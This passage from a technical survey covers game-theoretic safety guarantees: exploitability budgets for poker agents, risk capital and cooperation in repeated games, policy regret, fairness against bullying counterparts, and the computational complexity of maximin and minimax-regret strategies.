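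*Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (Ge, Xu and colleagues, 2024) starts from the same observation as Jeary and Turrini, that a strategy computed with limited resources is already somewhat exploitable. It requires only that adapting to an opponent does not make the strategy more exploitable.

### Checking each strategy before playing it

Two studies from 2026 put explicit budgets on exploitation. In *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, Li and Huang (2026) compute the exact worst case of every candidate strategy before the agent plays it, and reject any whose exploitability is over budget. A wrong prediction can then reduce the agent's profit but cannot push its exploitability over budget. In Leduc hold'em, a small poker game with two betting rounds, this check takes about three milliseconds, while computing the candidate takes almost seven seconds.

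The agent played 800-hand matches of Leduc poker against 24 flawed opponents, with an exploitability budget of 0.15 chips per hand. In the final fifth of each match, it earned 0.209 chips per hand more than equilibrium play would have. A second agent used the same predictions but played a best reply half the time. It gained 0.227 chips per hand, only 0.018 more, but one of its strategies was exploitable for 2.04 chips per hand, almost 14 times the budget.

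Li and Huang also tested the agent against an opponent that played badly to lure it away from equilibrium and then switched to best replies. The agent lost 0.009 chips per hand, while the same system without a budget lost 1.25. The agent stayed within its guarantee in all 36,000 hands they audited across three games.

Playing safely gives up a lot of profit. An agent that knew each opponent's strategy could have gained 1.169 chips per hand, more than five times what the safe agent gained. Much of the difficulty is in gathering enough data to confirm an opponent's errors. Of the 12 opponents whose errors were small and spread over many decisions, the safe agent confirmed enough errors to exploit only one within 800 hands and seven within 5,000.

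The budget is also a weaker guarantee than Ganzfried and Sandholm's ledger, because it limits the loss on each hand but not the total. Over 800 hands, a budget of 0.15 chips per hand allows an expected loss of 120 chips, while the ledger allows no expected loss.

*SafeAdapt-Poker* (Hu, Hu et al., 2026) instead sets one budget for a whole session. The agent spends it by moving its action probabilities away from those of a near-equilibrium strategy, and gifts from the opponent never refill it. The agent learns to save some of the budget for better opportunities later. In one test, it still had enough left for 78% of the valuable late decisions, compared with 63% when it considered only the current hand. The table shows some of the paper's results in Leduc, relative to the near-equilibrium strategy.

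| Method | Gain against weak opponents | Change against the worst opponent tested | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-equilibrium play | 0 | 0 | 0.016 |
| Best reply to the prediction | 0.110 | −0.185 | 0.156 |
| Restricted Nash response | 0.041 | −0.042 | 0.058 |
| Liu and colleagues | 0.056 | −0.035 | 0.047 |
| Ge and colleagues | 0.059 | −0.030 | 0.041 |
| Hu and colleagues | 0.072 | −0.013 | 0.026 |

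The newest method gains about two thirds as much as the best reply and, against the worst opponent tested, loses a fifteenth as much. Its formal guarantee is much looser than these results. If the session payoff lies between −U and U and the budget is B, the agent's expected loss relative to near-equilibrium play is at most U√(2B). Even a budget of 0.02 allows an expected loss of up to a fifth of U.

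### When folds hide the cards

An agent cannot exploit an opponent's mistakes if it never sees them. In poker, a player who folds does not show their cards, so an agent that studies only the hands it has seen will conclude that its opponent never folds those hands, no matter how many it studies.

*Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (Guo, 2026) recovers the missing information from the known odds of the deal. Suppose the opponent is dealt a weak hand half the time, and the agent always bets and then lets the hand run to the end. If weak hands appear at the end of only 20% of all deals, the opponent must have folded a weak hand in another 30% of deals, which means it folds 60% of its weak hands.

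The agent's normal strategy may rarely bet in that situation, and betting just to see the cards can lose money. Guo requires every strategy the agent plays, including these probes, to have a worst-case expected payoff above a fixed floor. He then calculates how often a probe can reach a given situation under this rule. If the normal strategy never reaches that situation, halving the permitted loss doubles the number of hands the agent needs, at least when that loss is small.

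Guo tested each method over a million hands of a simplified version of hold'em's last two betting rounds, against an opponent that folded too often in the final round. The floor was 0.5 chips per hand below the normal strategy's guarantee. Using only public actions, the agent could certify a gain of 0.485 chips per hand. The certified gain was 0.588 with random probing and 0.692 with probing where the public record looked suspicious. In the last case, the actual gain was 0.810, close to the maximum of 0.828 for any strategy whose guarantee met the floor.

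Probing matters even more when an opponent's public actions look normal. Guo built an opponent that folded and called exactly as often as an equilibrium player, but with the wrong hands. From public actions alone, the agent could never justify departing from its normal strategy, which guaranteed −0.065. With probes, it could certify a payoff of 0.684 after 100,000 hands and 0.794 after ten million, out of a possible 0.815.

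All the probes and final strategies passed an independent check against the floor. A floor 0.5 chips below the guarantee is lenient, though, when the ante is 1 chip. With 0.1 chips of slack, the certified gain against the opponent that folded too often was 0.271, compared with 0.174 without probing. The gains also depend on the opponent's strategy staying fixed, whereas the floor holds even if it changes.

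### Outside zero-sum games

The accounting also works in general-sum games, because it compares the agent's expected payoff with its security level and the proof never uses the opponent's payoffs. However, the agent must start from a maximin strategy, because an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees the security level. Damer and Gini, in *Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games*, had already extended ε-safe play beyond zero-sum games with their restricted response.

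Outside zero-sum games, an opponent's loss need not be the agent's gain. In the Stag Hunt, defecting on a cooperator lowers the counterpart's payoff by a whole point and the agent's own by 1/4. Gifts also need not be mistakes. If a counterpart cooperates while a maximin agent defects, the agent gets 3/4 instead of its guaranteed 1/4, and its ledger grows by 1/2. The counterpart may have cooperated in the hope that the agent would do the same, and the agent could use that half point to cover the risk of cooperating in return.

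## Repeated games: how much cooperation a guarantee allows

Agents that meet many times can reward and punish each other, which can make cooperation worthwhile even in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A worst-case guarantee then covers the agent's total payoff over all the rounds. With the payoffs used so far, the security level of the Prisoner's Dilemma is 1/4 per round, or n/4 over n rounds.

### Who cooperates first

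An agent that must guarantee itself the full n/4 cannot be the first to cooperate. Suppose it cooperates with probability α in the first round and its counterpart always defects. It expects (1 − α)/4 in that round and at most 1/4 in each later one, so its expected total is at least α/4 below n/4. If its counterpart cooperates first, the agent earns more than the guarantee requires and can risk the surplus by cooperating in return. Two agents of this kind will therefore defect in every round, because neither can cooperate first.

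Allowing the agent to fall slightly below the security level removes the deadlock. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the counterpart's previous move. The first time the counterpart defects on it, it earns 1/4 less than the security level. It then defects until the counterpart cooperates again, and in that round it earns 3/4 more than the security level, which more than recovers the loss. Its total over n rounds therefore never falls more than 1/4 below n/4. Over 100 rounds, that shortfall is at most 1% of the guaranteed total of 25, while two tit-for-tat players earn 75 each.

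An agent with an allowance below 1/4 cannot cooperate with certainty in the first round, but it can start with a small probability of cooperating and increase it in later rounds.

### Risk capital

Roman and colleagues call the amount of payoff that an agent is willing to lose its risk capital. They treat cooperation as an investment, which puts some capital at risk now and may return more later. Their algorithm is called ARCTIC, after the initials of the paper's title. It starts with risk capital ε = 0, and in each round the agent

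1. forms a belief that gives weight 1 − ε to an adversary and weight ε to a counterpart that rewards cooperation,
2. plays a best reply to this belief, and
3. adds to ε its expected payoff against what the counterpart did, minus the security level, up to a maximum of 1.

The rewarding counterpart in step 1 cooperates more in later rounds if the agent cooperates with probability at least x in the current round, and less if it does not. This resembles tit-for-tat, except that the imagined counterpart sees the agent's intended probability of cooperating as well as its action. In steps 1 and 2, an ARCTIC agent in effect follows the robust Bayesian rule with ε-contamination, but with the weights swapped, so that ε is the weight on the hopeful forecast. This weight grows with the agent's winnings.

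The algorithm is slightly less safe than its accounting suggests, because the agent can risk more than its capital when it weighs a loss in this round against the cooperation it hopes for later. In the paper's simulations, each later round counts for 90% of the one before. Under the condition that Roman and colleagues derive, the agent may then cooperate half the time in the Prisoner's Dilemma once its capital reaches about 0.02, although this puts 1/8 at risk. Its losses beyond its capital stay below 1/4 in total, since it stops cooperating when its capital is gone.

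### How fast trust can grow

Roman and colleagues also prove a theorem about how quickly an ε-safe agent can come to cooperate fully. They assume that defecting is the safe action, that joint cooperation is best for the players together, and that the counterpart repays cooperation. More exactly, the agent's expected payoff in a round exceeds its security level by at most d times the probability with which it cooperated in the round before. Let αₖ be the highest probability of cooperating in round k that the allowance permits, and let C be d divided by the loss from cooperating with a defector. Then

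αₖ = αₖ₋₁ + Cαₖ₋₂,

and the probability grows by a factor that approaches (1 + √(1 + 4C))/2 per round.

If C = 1, this is the rule that generates the Fibonacci numbers, and the growth factor is the golden ratio, about 1.618. Take ε = 0.01 and suppose that the agent loses a whole point when it cooperates with a defector. The agent can then cooperate with probability 1%, 1%, 2%, 3%, 5%, 8%, 13%, 21%, 34%, 55% and 89% in successive rounds, and always after that. The theorem's estimate of the delay is log(1/ε)/log(1.618) = 9.6, or about 10 rounds. Making the allowance ten times smaller adds about five more. The payoff lost to this slow start does not grow with the length of the game, so it hardly matters in a long game.

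The recursion gives an upper limit because it leaves out what the agent loses by cooperating. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with the usual payoffs, an agent that cooperates with probability α loses α/4. If the counterpart defects in the first round and plays tit-for-tat from then on, the agent gains 3α/4 a round later. An agent that starts with 0.01 to risk, and always risks as much as it can, cooperates with probability 4% in round 1, 12% in round 3, 36% in round 5 and 100% in round 7. It has to defect in rounds 2, 4 and 6 while it waits for the gain. From round 9 it can cooperate every time.

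All this requires a counterpart that responds to small amounts of cooperation. If the counterpart waits until the agent cooperates at least half the time, it will never reciprocate the first 4%, and the agent will lose its 0.01 and stop. The loss is small, but a very small allowance may therefore produce no cooperation at all.

### ARCTIC over 100 rounds

Roman and colleagues trained neural networks by reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, and had them play 100 rounds of each game. They compared ARCTIC with a standard learner and with an agent that simply believed its counterpart would reward cooperation. The table gives each agent's average total.

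| Agent | Prisoner's Dilemma, against a defector | Prisoner's Dilemma, against a copy | Stag Hunt, against a defector | Stag Hunt, against a copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard learner | 25.0 | 25.0 | 0.1 | 99.5 |
| Believes cooperation will be rewarded | 9.9 | 55.2 | 0.3 | 98.7 |
| ARCTIC, starting capital 0 | 24.8 | 34.1 | 24.9 | 27.0 |
| ARCTIC, starting capital 1 | 24.6 | 45.4 | 24.6 | 73.4 |

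The guarantee is 25 in both games, and full cooperation would earn 75 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 100 in the Stag Hunt. Both versions of ARCTIC stay within half a point of the guarantee against a defector. In the Stag Hunt, raising the starting capital from 0 to 1 lowers ARCTIC's score against a defector by about a quarter of a point and raises its score against a copy of itself by 46 points. In principle, two agents that start with no capital should defect throughout. Presumably an occasional random action started them cooperating.

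These results support the claim that accepting a little risk can allow a lot of cooperation, but the scores are not very good. Without errors, tit-for-tat would score 24.75 against a defector in either game, and 75 or 100 against a copy of itself, depending on the game. All of these scores are higher than those of the better version of ARCTIC. But ARCTIC can work with less risk and does not need a ready-made rule for each game. It does need to know the security level and to recognise cooperation, and Roman and colleagues acknowledge that both become harder in larger environments.

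### Regret when the counterpart reacts

Regret also needs care in repeated games. The usual measure, external regret, compares the agent's total with what the best single action would have earned against the moves that the counterpart actually made. If the agent played a₁, a₂, … and the counterpart played b₁, b₂, …, it is

maxₐ Σₜ u(a, bₜ) − Σₜ u(aₜ, bₜ).

External regret compares an agent's payoff with what the best fixed action would have earned against the same moves by its counterpart. This makes sense only if the counterpart would have made those moves whatever the agent did. *Towards Minimizing Disappointment in Repeated Games* (Crandall, 2014) illustrates the problem with a Prisoner's Dilemma that pays each player 0.6 for joint cooperation and 0.2 for joint defection. Over 20 rounds against tit-for-tat, an agent that always cooperates averages 0.6 per round, while one that always defects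 averages 0.24. Yet the defector has no external regret, because defecting was the best response to every move tit-for-tat made. The cooperator has an external regret of 0.4 per round, because defecting against the same cooperative moves would have earned 1 per round.

Policy regret corrects this by letting the counterpart react. Let V(r) be the total the agent would have earned if it had followed strategy r from the first round, with the counterpart responding to r in its own way. The policy regret of an agent that followed s is

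maxᵣ V(r) − V(s),

where r ranges over a stated set of alternatives. With "always cooperate" and "always defect" as the alternatives, the defector's policy regret against tit-for-tat is 0.36 per round and the cooperator's is zero.

*Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (2024) treats the zero-sum problem as a special case of minimizing policy regret. If the counterpart always gives the worst possible reply to the agent's strategy, V(r) is the guaranteed payoff of strategy r, so an agent that plays maximin has no policy regret.

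*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) proves that keeping either external regret or policy regret low can force the other to grow in proportion to the number of rounds. This happens against tit-for-tat in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where an agent must defect in almost every round to keep external regret low and cooperate in almost every round to keep policy regret low.

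Arora and colleagues also show that the conflict disappears if both players use learning algorithms that have low external regret and respond only slowly to recent moves. But two such learners still end up defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Their policy regret is low because this version of the measure covers only the effect of acting differently over the last few rounds, which would not have changed the other player's behaviour much.

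### Unforgiving counterparts

An agent cannot guarantee low policy regret if its counterpart may follow any strategy. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, a strict counterpart cooperates until the agent first defects, and then defects forever. A perverse counterpart cooperates until the agent first cooperates, and then defects forever. An agent that knew which it faced could earn 3/4 per round from the strict one by always cooperating, or 1 per round from the perverse one by always defecting. But the agent must choose its first action before it can tell them apart, and the wrong choice makes the counterpart defect forever.

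Let p be the probability that it cooperates in the first round. In a long game, its average regret is (1 − p)/2 against the strict counterpart and 3p/4 against the perverse one. These are equal at p = 0.4, where both are 0.3 per round, and no strategy can do better against both. The rules lead to different first moves:

| Rule | Chance of cooperating first | Average against the strict counterpart | Average against the perverse one |
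|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin over all behaviour | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Minimax regret over these two | 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| Robust Bayesian, any belief about which of the two it is | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

The payoff guarantee of 1/4 survives in every row. It is only the regret guarantee that fails.

Loftin and Oliehoek (2022), in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, give a similar example with a coordination game. They concede that such grudges may seem unrealistic between agents that want to cooperate, but point out that an agent might well switch to a suboptimal "safety" strategy after a partner's early mistakes. A counterpart with its own worst-case guarantee could do this, and would be unforgiving to everyone who meets it if it permanently fell back on maximin play after one bad experience.

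A partner's forgiveness is not enough to guarantee that a learning agent's average regret falls to zero. Loftin and Oliehoek consider forgiving partners, against whom an agent that commits to a fixed action eventually earns the same long-run average payoff, whatever happened before. In a game where both players earn 1 if they choose the same one of N actions and 0 otherwise, they construct, for any learning algorithm, a forgiving partner against which its average regret is at least about ½((N − 2)/N)². This bound is about 0.06 for three actions and approaches 1/2 as N grows.

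The construction depends on whether the learner eventually settles on one action. If it does, the partner plays at random until the learner has almost certainly settled, then matches only the action the learner was least likely to settle on. If the learner keeps exploring, the partner calculates how long the learner will probably stay with each action and starts matching that action only after that time, so the learner gives up on each action just before the partner would have matched it.

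A partner like this must know the learner's algorithm, and in some cases no computer program could carry out its strategy. A milder, practical worry is that a partner may adapt slowly. Fictitious play, a standard learning rule, gives a best reply to the average of the other player's past actions. If an agent has chosen one action for 1,000 rounds and then switches, a partner that uses fictitious play may take another 1,000 rounds to adjust.

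### Limits on memory

The usual solution is to assume that the counterpart remembers only recent play. In *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026), for instance, the adversary responds only to the agent's last m strategies. Once the agent has kept to one strategy for m episodes, the adversary's response settles, and the agent can measure the strategy's value.

Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, use a version of policy regret that compares the agent with strategies that may react to the history and change over time, which allows tit-for-tat as an alternative. They prove that no agent can guarantee low regret of this kind unless the alternatives change slowly and both the alternatives and the counterparts have imperfect memory. Even a memory of only the last round can be too much for an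 alternative strategy, because a player can encode older information in its own actions and so carry it forward indefinitely.

The analysis therefore assumes that the influence of past events fades exponentially. Under this condition, the simplest algorithm keeps regret low in a weaker sense that counts only deviations in a single round. With two players, however, the theorem covers only counterparts whose probability of taking any action never changes by more than a factor of 8/7, whatever has happened. In a game with two actions, such a counterpart can vary its rate of cooperation by at most seven percentage points, so it can hardly punish or reward the other player. A second algorithm covers more responsive counterparts, including tit-for-tat with occasional random actions, as long as they change their strategies slowly.

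Liu and colleagues found that two learners using the simpler algorithm tended towards the better equilibrium in a simulated Stag Hunt. This is encouraging, but the learners played only against copies of themselves.

### Disappointment in practice

Crandall takes a more empirical approach and measures an agent's "disappointment", its policy regret relative to a set of experts, each of which may be a whole strategy or learning algorithm. He first shows that no agent can guarantee low disappointment. For example, a counterpart might cooperate for 100 rounds and then keep cooperating only if the agent's first 100 actions matched a secret sequence. An expert that happens to play the sequence and then defects would average nearly 1 in a long game. An agent that doesn't know the sequence can guarantee only its security level of 0.2, so its disappointment could be nearly 0.8 per round.

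Since no guarantee is possible, Crandall measured disappointment against algorithms that other researchers have proposed. He tested, in ten games, four methods of choosing among experts against twelve counterparts, which included fixed strategies, reinforcement learners and the four methods themselves. Exp3, a popular method with a proven bound on its external regret, did worst of the four against every counterpart.

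He then added a filter to each method. The agent starts with a high aspiration level and considers only experts that could meet it. If its payoffs fall short, it lowers that level and also considers experts with lower potential payoffs. All four methods improved, and within 1,000 rounds each had an average disappointment below 0.05, with payoffs scaled from 0 to 1. Crandall attributes the improvement mainly to predictability. An agent that tries every expert in turn looks incoherent to its counterpart, which then has trouble finding a compromise with it.

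The filtered methods also have a loose worst-case guarantee. The agent switches to maximin play if its total falls 100 points below what it would have earned at the security level. In 1,000 rounds of Crandall's Prisoner's Dilemma, the security level comes to 200 points. The agent could lose half of that before the safeguard took effect, whereas ARCTIC's starting capital was at most one point. In many of the tests the agent never needed the safeguard, so the low disappointment is little evidence of how safe these agents are against real adversaries.

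### Above the guarantee but below a fair share

An agent can stay above its security level for the whole game and still be exploited. Suppose a counterpart in the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates 40% of the time as long as the agent always cooperates, but defects forever if the agent ever defects. If the agent always cooperates, it averages 0.30 per round and the counterpart averages 0.90, whereas mutual cooperation would give each of them 0.75. The agent's risk capital still grows by an average of 0.05 per round, so by that measure its cooperation counts as a success. Roman and colleagues acknowledge that an ARCTIC agent can be exploited in this way.

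Minimizing policy regret does not help, because giving in is the agent's best reply once this counterpart has committed itself. Giving in yields 0.30 instead of 0.25, which makes it reasonable if the agent meets the counterpart by chance, but it is a poor policy if other designers can find out how the agent behaves, because they will then have a reason to build counterparts that make such demands.

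DiGiovanni and Tewari (2022), in *Balancing Adaptability and Non-exploitability in Repeated Games*, try to remove that reason. They define a fair outcome as the one that maximises the smaller of the two players' gains over their security levels. In their version of Chicken, the payoffs are as follows, with the agent's first.

| | Counterpart yields | Counterpart insists |
|---|---|---|
| Agent yields | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.25, 1 |
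| Agent insists | 1, 0.25 | 0, 0 |

Each player's security level is 0.25. The fair outcome is for the players to take turns insisting, which gives each an average of 0.625. A counterpart that always insists gets 1 against any agent that learns the best reply, while the agent gets only its security level of 0.25.

Their algorithm, LAFF (short for Lead and Follow Fairly), deals with a limited range of opponents and sets a different target for each:

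- Against an opponent with a fixed rule based on the last few rounds, the target is the most that anyone could earn from it. Every action must keep some positive probability, which rules out permanent grudges.
- Against an opponent that learns the best reply to the agent, the target is the agent's fair share if the opponent insists on fairness, and otherwise the most the agent can extract.
- Against an adversary, the target is the security level.

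The agent does not know which kind it faces. It starts with the approach that has the highest target payoff and switches to another when its average payoff falls short of the target by more than chance would explain. Under the fairness condition, the agent stops searching for the best reply if it cannot earn a chosen "fair value" from an opponent with a fixed rule. It then plays its part of the fair outcome, punishing the opponent if necessary. DiGiovanni and Tewari prove that, with high probability, total regret grows roughly in proportion to T^(2/3) over T rounds, so average regret tends to zero. They also prove that a bully gains nothing in the long run compared with the fair outcome.

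With this protection, the agent loses its worst-case guarantee. When a counterpart in Chicken always insists, LAFF still takes turns. This lowers the counterpart's average from 1 to 0.5, which is less than its fair share, but it also lowers the agent's average to 0.125, half its security level. The theorem excludes adversaries that do better than their fair share when the agent plays maximin, because the agent cannot distinguish them from bullies.

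DiGiovanni and Tewari tested LAFF against seven other algorithms in 11 games of 200,000 rounds. A bullying algorithm averaged 0.91 as the first player and 0.85 as the second against Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learner, but 0.61 in both roles against LAFF. Limiting the bully in this way lowered LAFF's own averages to 0.49 and 0.55, compared with 0.63 and 0.68 for Q-learning. Two copies of LAFF averaged 0.77 and 0.74, and neither user could have gained by switching to another of the algorithms. The same was true of a bully paired with Q-learning, so fairness is not the only convention that could become established. In three of the games, LAFF's regret kept growing steadily against some of the opponents it was designed to handle.

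As DiGiovanni and Tewari acknowledge, a fixed standard of fairness may also lead two well-meaning agents to punish each other instead of cooperating, if they have different ideas of a fair division. LAFF does not treat every opponent fairly, since it takes as much as it can from one that will accept anything.

Whether an agent can demand a fair share without giving up its guarantee depends on the game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt, an agent punishes a bully by defecting, which is also the maximin action, so it still gets at least 1/4 per round when it refuses an unfair offer. In Chicken, the agent has to risk a payoff of 0 to punish a bully. It could cover the possible loss with risk capital it has already accumulated, but it will have none if its counterpart has insisted on an unfair share from the first round.

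## How hard each criterion is to compute

An agent can use a guarantee only if someone can compute the strategy that provides it. In a small one-shot game, computing it is easy under all three rules. In larger problems, maximin often remains practical to compute, while minimax regret tends to become much harder.

### Three linear programs

A linear program is the problem of finding numbers that maximize or minimize a weighted sum, subject to limits on other weighted sums of those numbers. Standard methods solve linear programs in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

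Let pᵢ be the probability that the agent chooses action i, and u(i, j) its payoff if the counterpart chooses column j. The probabilities cannot be negative and must add up to 1. The programs are:

- Maximin: maximize v, subject to Σᵢ pᵢu(i, j) ≥ v for every column j.
- Minimax regret: minimize r, subject to bⱼ − Σᵢ pᵢu(i, j) ≤ r for every column j, where bⱼ is the highest payoff in column j.
- Robust Bayesian: maximize v, subject to Σᵢ pᵢu(i, β) ≥ v for every corner β of the belief set.

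A corner is a belief that is not a mixture of other beliefs in the set. Checking the corners is enough because the expected payoff against a mixture of beliefs is an average of the payoffs against each one, so it cannot be lower than all of them. Under ε-contamination there is one corner per column, so the third program is the same size as the first.

In the Stag Hunt, where the agent cooperates with probability p, the regret program is to minimize r subject to (1 − p)/4 ≤ r and p/4 ≤ r. Adding the two conditions gives 1/4 ≤ 2r, so r is at least 1/8. The agent achieves this minimum with p = 1/2, the same coin toss as before.

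Hargreaves Heap and Seven note that minimax regret amounts to a transformed game against Nature. If we replace every payoff with minus its regret, any program that finds maximin strategies will also find the regret minimizer.

Nash equilibria are harder to find, even with two players. In an equilibrium, every action a player uses must be a best reply, so a solver has to work out which actions both players use, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of actions. Hargreaves Heap and Seven point out that nobody knows a polynomial-time method for finding mixed equilibria, and that deciding whether a game has an equilibrium with certain natural properties is NP-hard. A fast method for an NP-hard problem would also solve thousands of other problems that have no known fast method, such as finding the shortest tour through a list of cities. Whether such methods exist is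 the P versus NP question, which was still open in December 2026, according to Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026).

### Game trees

In a game with several moves, a pure strategy specifies an action for every situation the agent might face. With 30 situations and two actions in each, there are about a billion pure strategies, far too many to list in a payoff matrix.

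The sequence form avoids the matrix by giving each sequence of the agent's own actions a weight, which is the product of the probabilities of those actions. Suppose a poker player bets 60% of the time and, if the opponent then raises, calls half the time and folds otherwise. "Bet" has weight 0.6, and "bet, then call" and "bet, then fold" have weight 0.3 each. The weights of the possible first actions must add up to 1, and the weights at each later decision must add up to the weight of the sequence that led there. With 30 situations of two actions each, the agent needs only 61 weights, including one for the empty sequence. *Efficient Φ-Regret Minimization with Low-Degree Swap Deviations in Extensive-Form Games* (2024) uses a similar representation for pure strategies, in which every weight is 0 or 1.

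The agent's expected payoff against any fixed strategy is linear in these weights. To cover the worst case, the maximin program adds one unknown for each situation the counterpart might face and one condition for each of the counterpart's actions. Each unknown represents the lowest payoff the counterpart can hold the agent to from that situation. This linear program grows in proportion to the game tree, as long as both players remember what they have seen and done.

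Regret does not break up into smaller problems, because its benchmark depends on the counterpart's whole strategy. Each strategy the counterpart could follow has its own best reply, and there may be a billion such strategies. Suppose the agent can opt out at the start for a payoff of 0. Its regret for opting out is the most it could have earned with a perfectly cooperative counterpart. If both have private information, computing that amount means planning for two partners who cannot tell each other what they know, which is NP-hard. So even measuring the regret of a single strategy can be intractable.

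If no information is hidden, regret can be as easy to compute as maximin. *Reactive Synthesis Without Regret* (Hunter, Pérez and Raskin, 2015) studies games that go on forever and pay the long-run average. In the paper's example, the agent chooses between two routes, and the counterpart either lets it through or sends it back to choose again. Route A pays 2 if the agent gets through and 0 if the counterpart always sends it back. Route B pays 1 or 1/2 in the same two cases.

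A maximin agent always takes B. Its regret could be as high as 3/2, because the counterpart might block B when it would have opened A. An agent that always takes A has a regret of at most 1, so the regret minimizer takes A. Both calculations compare the worst outcome on the chosen route with the best outcome on the other, and neither requires listing the counterpart's strategies.

Limiting what the counterpart can do makes regret harder to minimize. The last column applies to all games of this type, and the other two apply to the example.

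| Counterpart's possible strategies | Regret minimizer's plan | Largest regret | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | Always take A | 1 | Same as maximin |
| The same choice every time at each point | Try A once, then take B if blocked | 0 | PSPACE-complete |
| A sequence fixed in advance | Always take A | 1/2 | Undecidable |

PSPACE-complete problems are at least as hard as the NP-complete problems mentioned so far, which are the NP-hard ones whose solutions are quick to check. No algorithm solves an undecidable problem in every case. Against an unrestricted counterpart, the agent can learn nothing about future moves from past ones. If the counterpart has fixed habits, the agent can learn them, so the algorithm must track everything the agent might have learned. Hunter and colleagues show that the undecidable case becomes NP-complete if the designer limits the agent's memory in advance.

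Even maximin has no known polynomial-time algorithm in these long-run average games. But *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists new quasipolynomial algorithms for them, which are only slightly slower than polynomial ones. These algorithms help equally with computing regret against an unrestricted counterpart.

Iterated regret minimization, which gave $97 in the Traveler's Dilemma, can also be computed efficiently on game trees with no hidden information. *Iterated Regret Minimization in Game Graphs* (2010) gives an algorithm that runs in time proportional to the square of the number of nodes, since each round removes at least one branch. For repeated play, *Adaptive Regret Minimization in Bounded-Memory Games* (2011) shows that keeping regret low is computationally hard, even if the benchmark accounts only for a counterpart that reacts to the agent over short periods.

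### Several counterparts

With several counterparts, the maximin program needs one condition for each combination of their actions. Ten counterparts with ten actions each have ten billion combinations, though many games have shortcuts. In the load-balancing game, for example, only the number of agents on each line matters.

The security level is the same whether or not the counterparts can coordinate, because the worst case for any fixed strategy of the agent is a particular combination of actions, which they could choose by accident. Coordination matters for how low they can hold the payoff of an agent that knows their strategies and plays a best reply. Hansen, Hansen and colleagues (2008), in *Approximability and Parameterized Complexity of Minmax Values*, call this payoff the threat value. With one counterpart, it equals the security level by the minimax theorem.

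In one of their cases, the payoff a player can guarantee itself is lower than the payoff its opponents can hold it to when they randomise independently. A courier chooses one of two roads, and two robbers each choose a road to watch. The courier gets 0 if both robbers watch its road and 1 otherwise. It can guarantee itself an expected payoff of 1/2 by tossing a coin, and the robbers can hold it to 1/2 if they share a coin toss. If they toss separate coins, they both watch the courier's road only a quarter of the time, so its expected payoff is 3/4, and no other independent strategies hold it lower.

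In a repeated game, an agent's threat value is the lowest payoff the other players can hold it to as punishment. By the folk theorem, roughly, players can sustain any achievable set of payoffs in equilibrium as long as each gets more than its threat value. For two players, a linear program gives the necessary threats. *The Myth of the Folk Theorem* (Borgs, Chayes and colleagues, 2007) proves that with three players, finding an equilibrium of an infinitely repeated game is as hard as finding one in a two-player one-shot game, even if every payoff is −1, 0 or 1. It also proves that closely approximating the threat value in three-player games is NP-hard.

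The threat value against independent counterparts can be irrational. In another example from Hansen and colleagues, restated here as a bet, two counterparts each turn a switch on or off. The agent bets that both are on, that the first is off, or that the second is off, and gets 1 if it is right. It can guarantee an expected payoff of 1/3 by choosing among the three bets with equal probability. Independent counterparts do best by each turning their switch on with probability of about 0.618, which holds the agent to (3 − √5)/2, or about 0.38. A linear program with rational inputs always has a rational optimal value, so it cannot produce this number directly.

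Hansen and colleagues give a method that is fast when the agent has few actions, but the exponent in its running time grows with the number of actions. They argued that this was essentially the best possible, assuming that problems such as 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle, take exponential time. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) reports that an OpenAI proof overturned this assumption in October 2026, so there may be a faster method. The NP-hardness result does not depend on the assumption.

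A designer may be safer assuming that the counterparts coordinate. *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem* (2013) responds to Borgs and colleagues with an approximate equilibrium in which the other players punish a deviator with a correlated strategy. Software agents can exchange encrypted messages, so they could secretly agree on random moves even if their victim intercepted every message. Assuming coordination also makes the threat value equal to the security level, which a linear program can compute.

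### Unknown environments

An agent may also be unsure how its environment responds to its actions. A Markov decision process describes an environment as a set of states, where each action brings a reward and has some probability of leading to each other state. In a robust Markov decision process, the agent knows only that these probabilities lie in some set. This uncertainty can include how a counterpart behaves.

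In 2005 Garud Iyengar, and separately Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui, showed that maximin is tractable if the uncertainty is independent across states and actions, a condition called rectangularity. The agent can then work backwards from the last step, assuming the worst at each one, because the worst outcome at one state never rules out the worst at another.

When the uncertainties are linked, the same method still gives a valid guarantee, but an overly pessimistic one. Suppose a delivery robot must cross two bridges. Either bridge can flood, but not both, and a flood reduces the robot's payoff by 1. Working backwards, the method gives a worst-case loss of 2, although the robot can lose at most 1.

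Finding the exact worst case is hard in general when uncertainties are linked. *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Engelen, Junges and colleagues, 2026) shows why by constructing environments in which the agent's chance of success is a polynomial in the unknown probabilities. If the agent has to survive several uncertain steps in a row, its chance of success is the product of the probabilities of surviving each step, and the same unknown probability can appear at many steps. Finding the worst case can then be as hard as checking whether a polynomial inequality holds for all permitted values of its variables.

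Engelen and colleagues prove that finding the policy with the smallest maximum regret is NP-hard even when the uncertainties are independent. This is because the agent's policy and the better policy it is compared with may rely on the same uncertain step. A failure at that step lowers both payoffs, so the case with the agent's lowest payoff may not be the case with its largest regret. If two policies share no uncertain steps, the largest gap between their payoffs is easy to compute.

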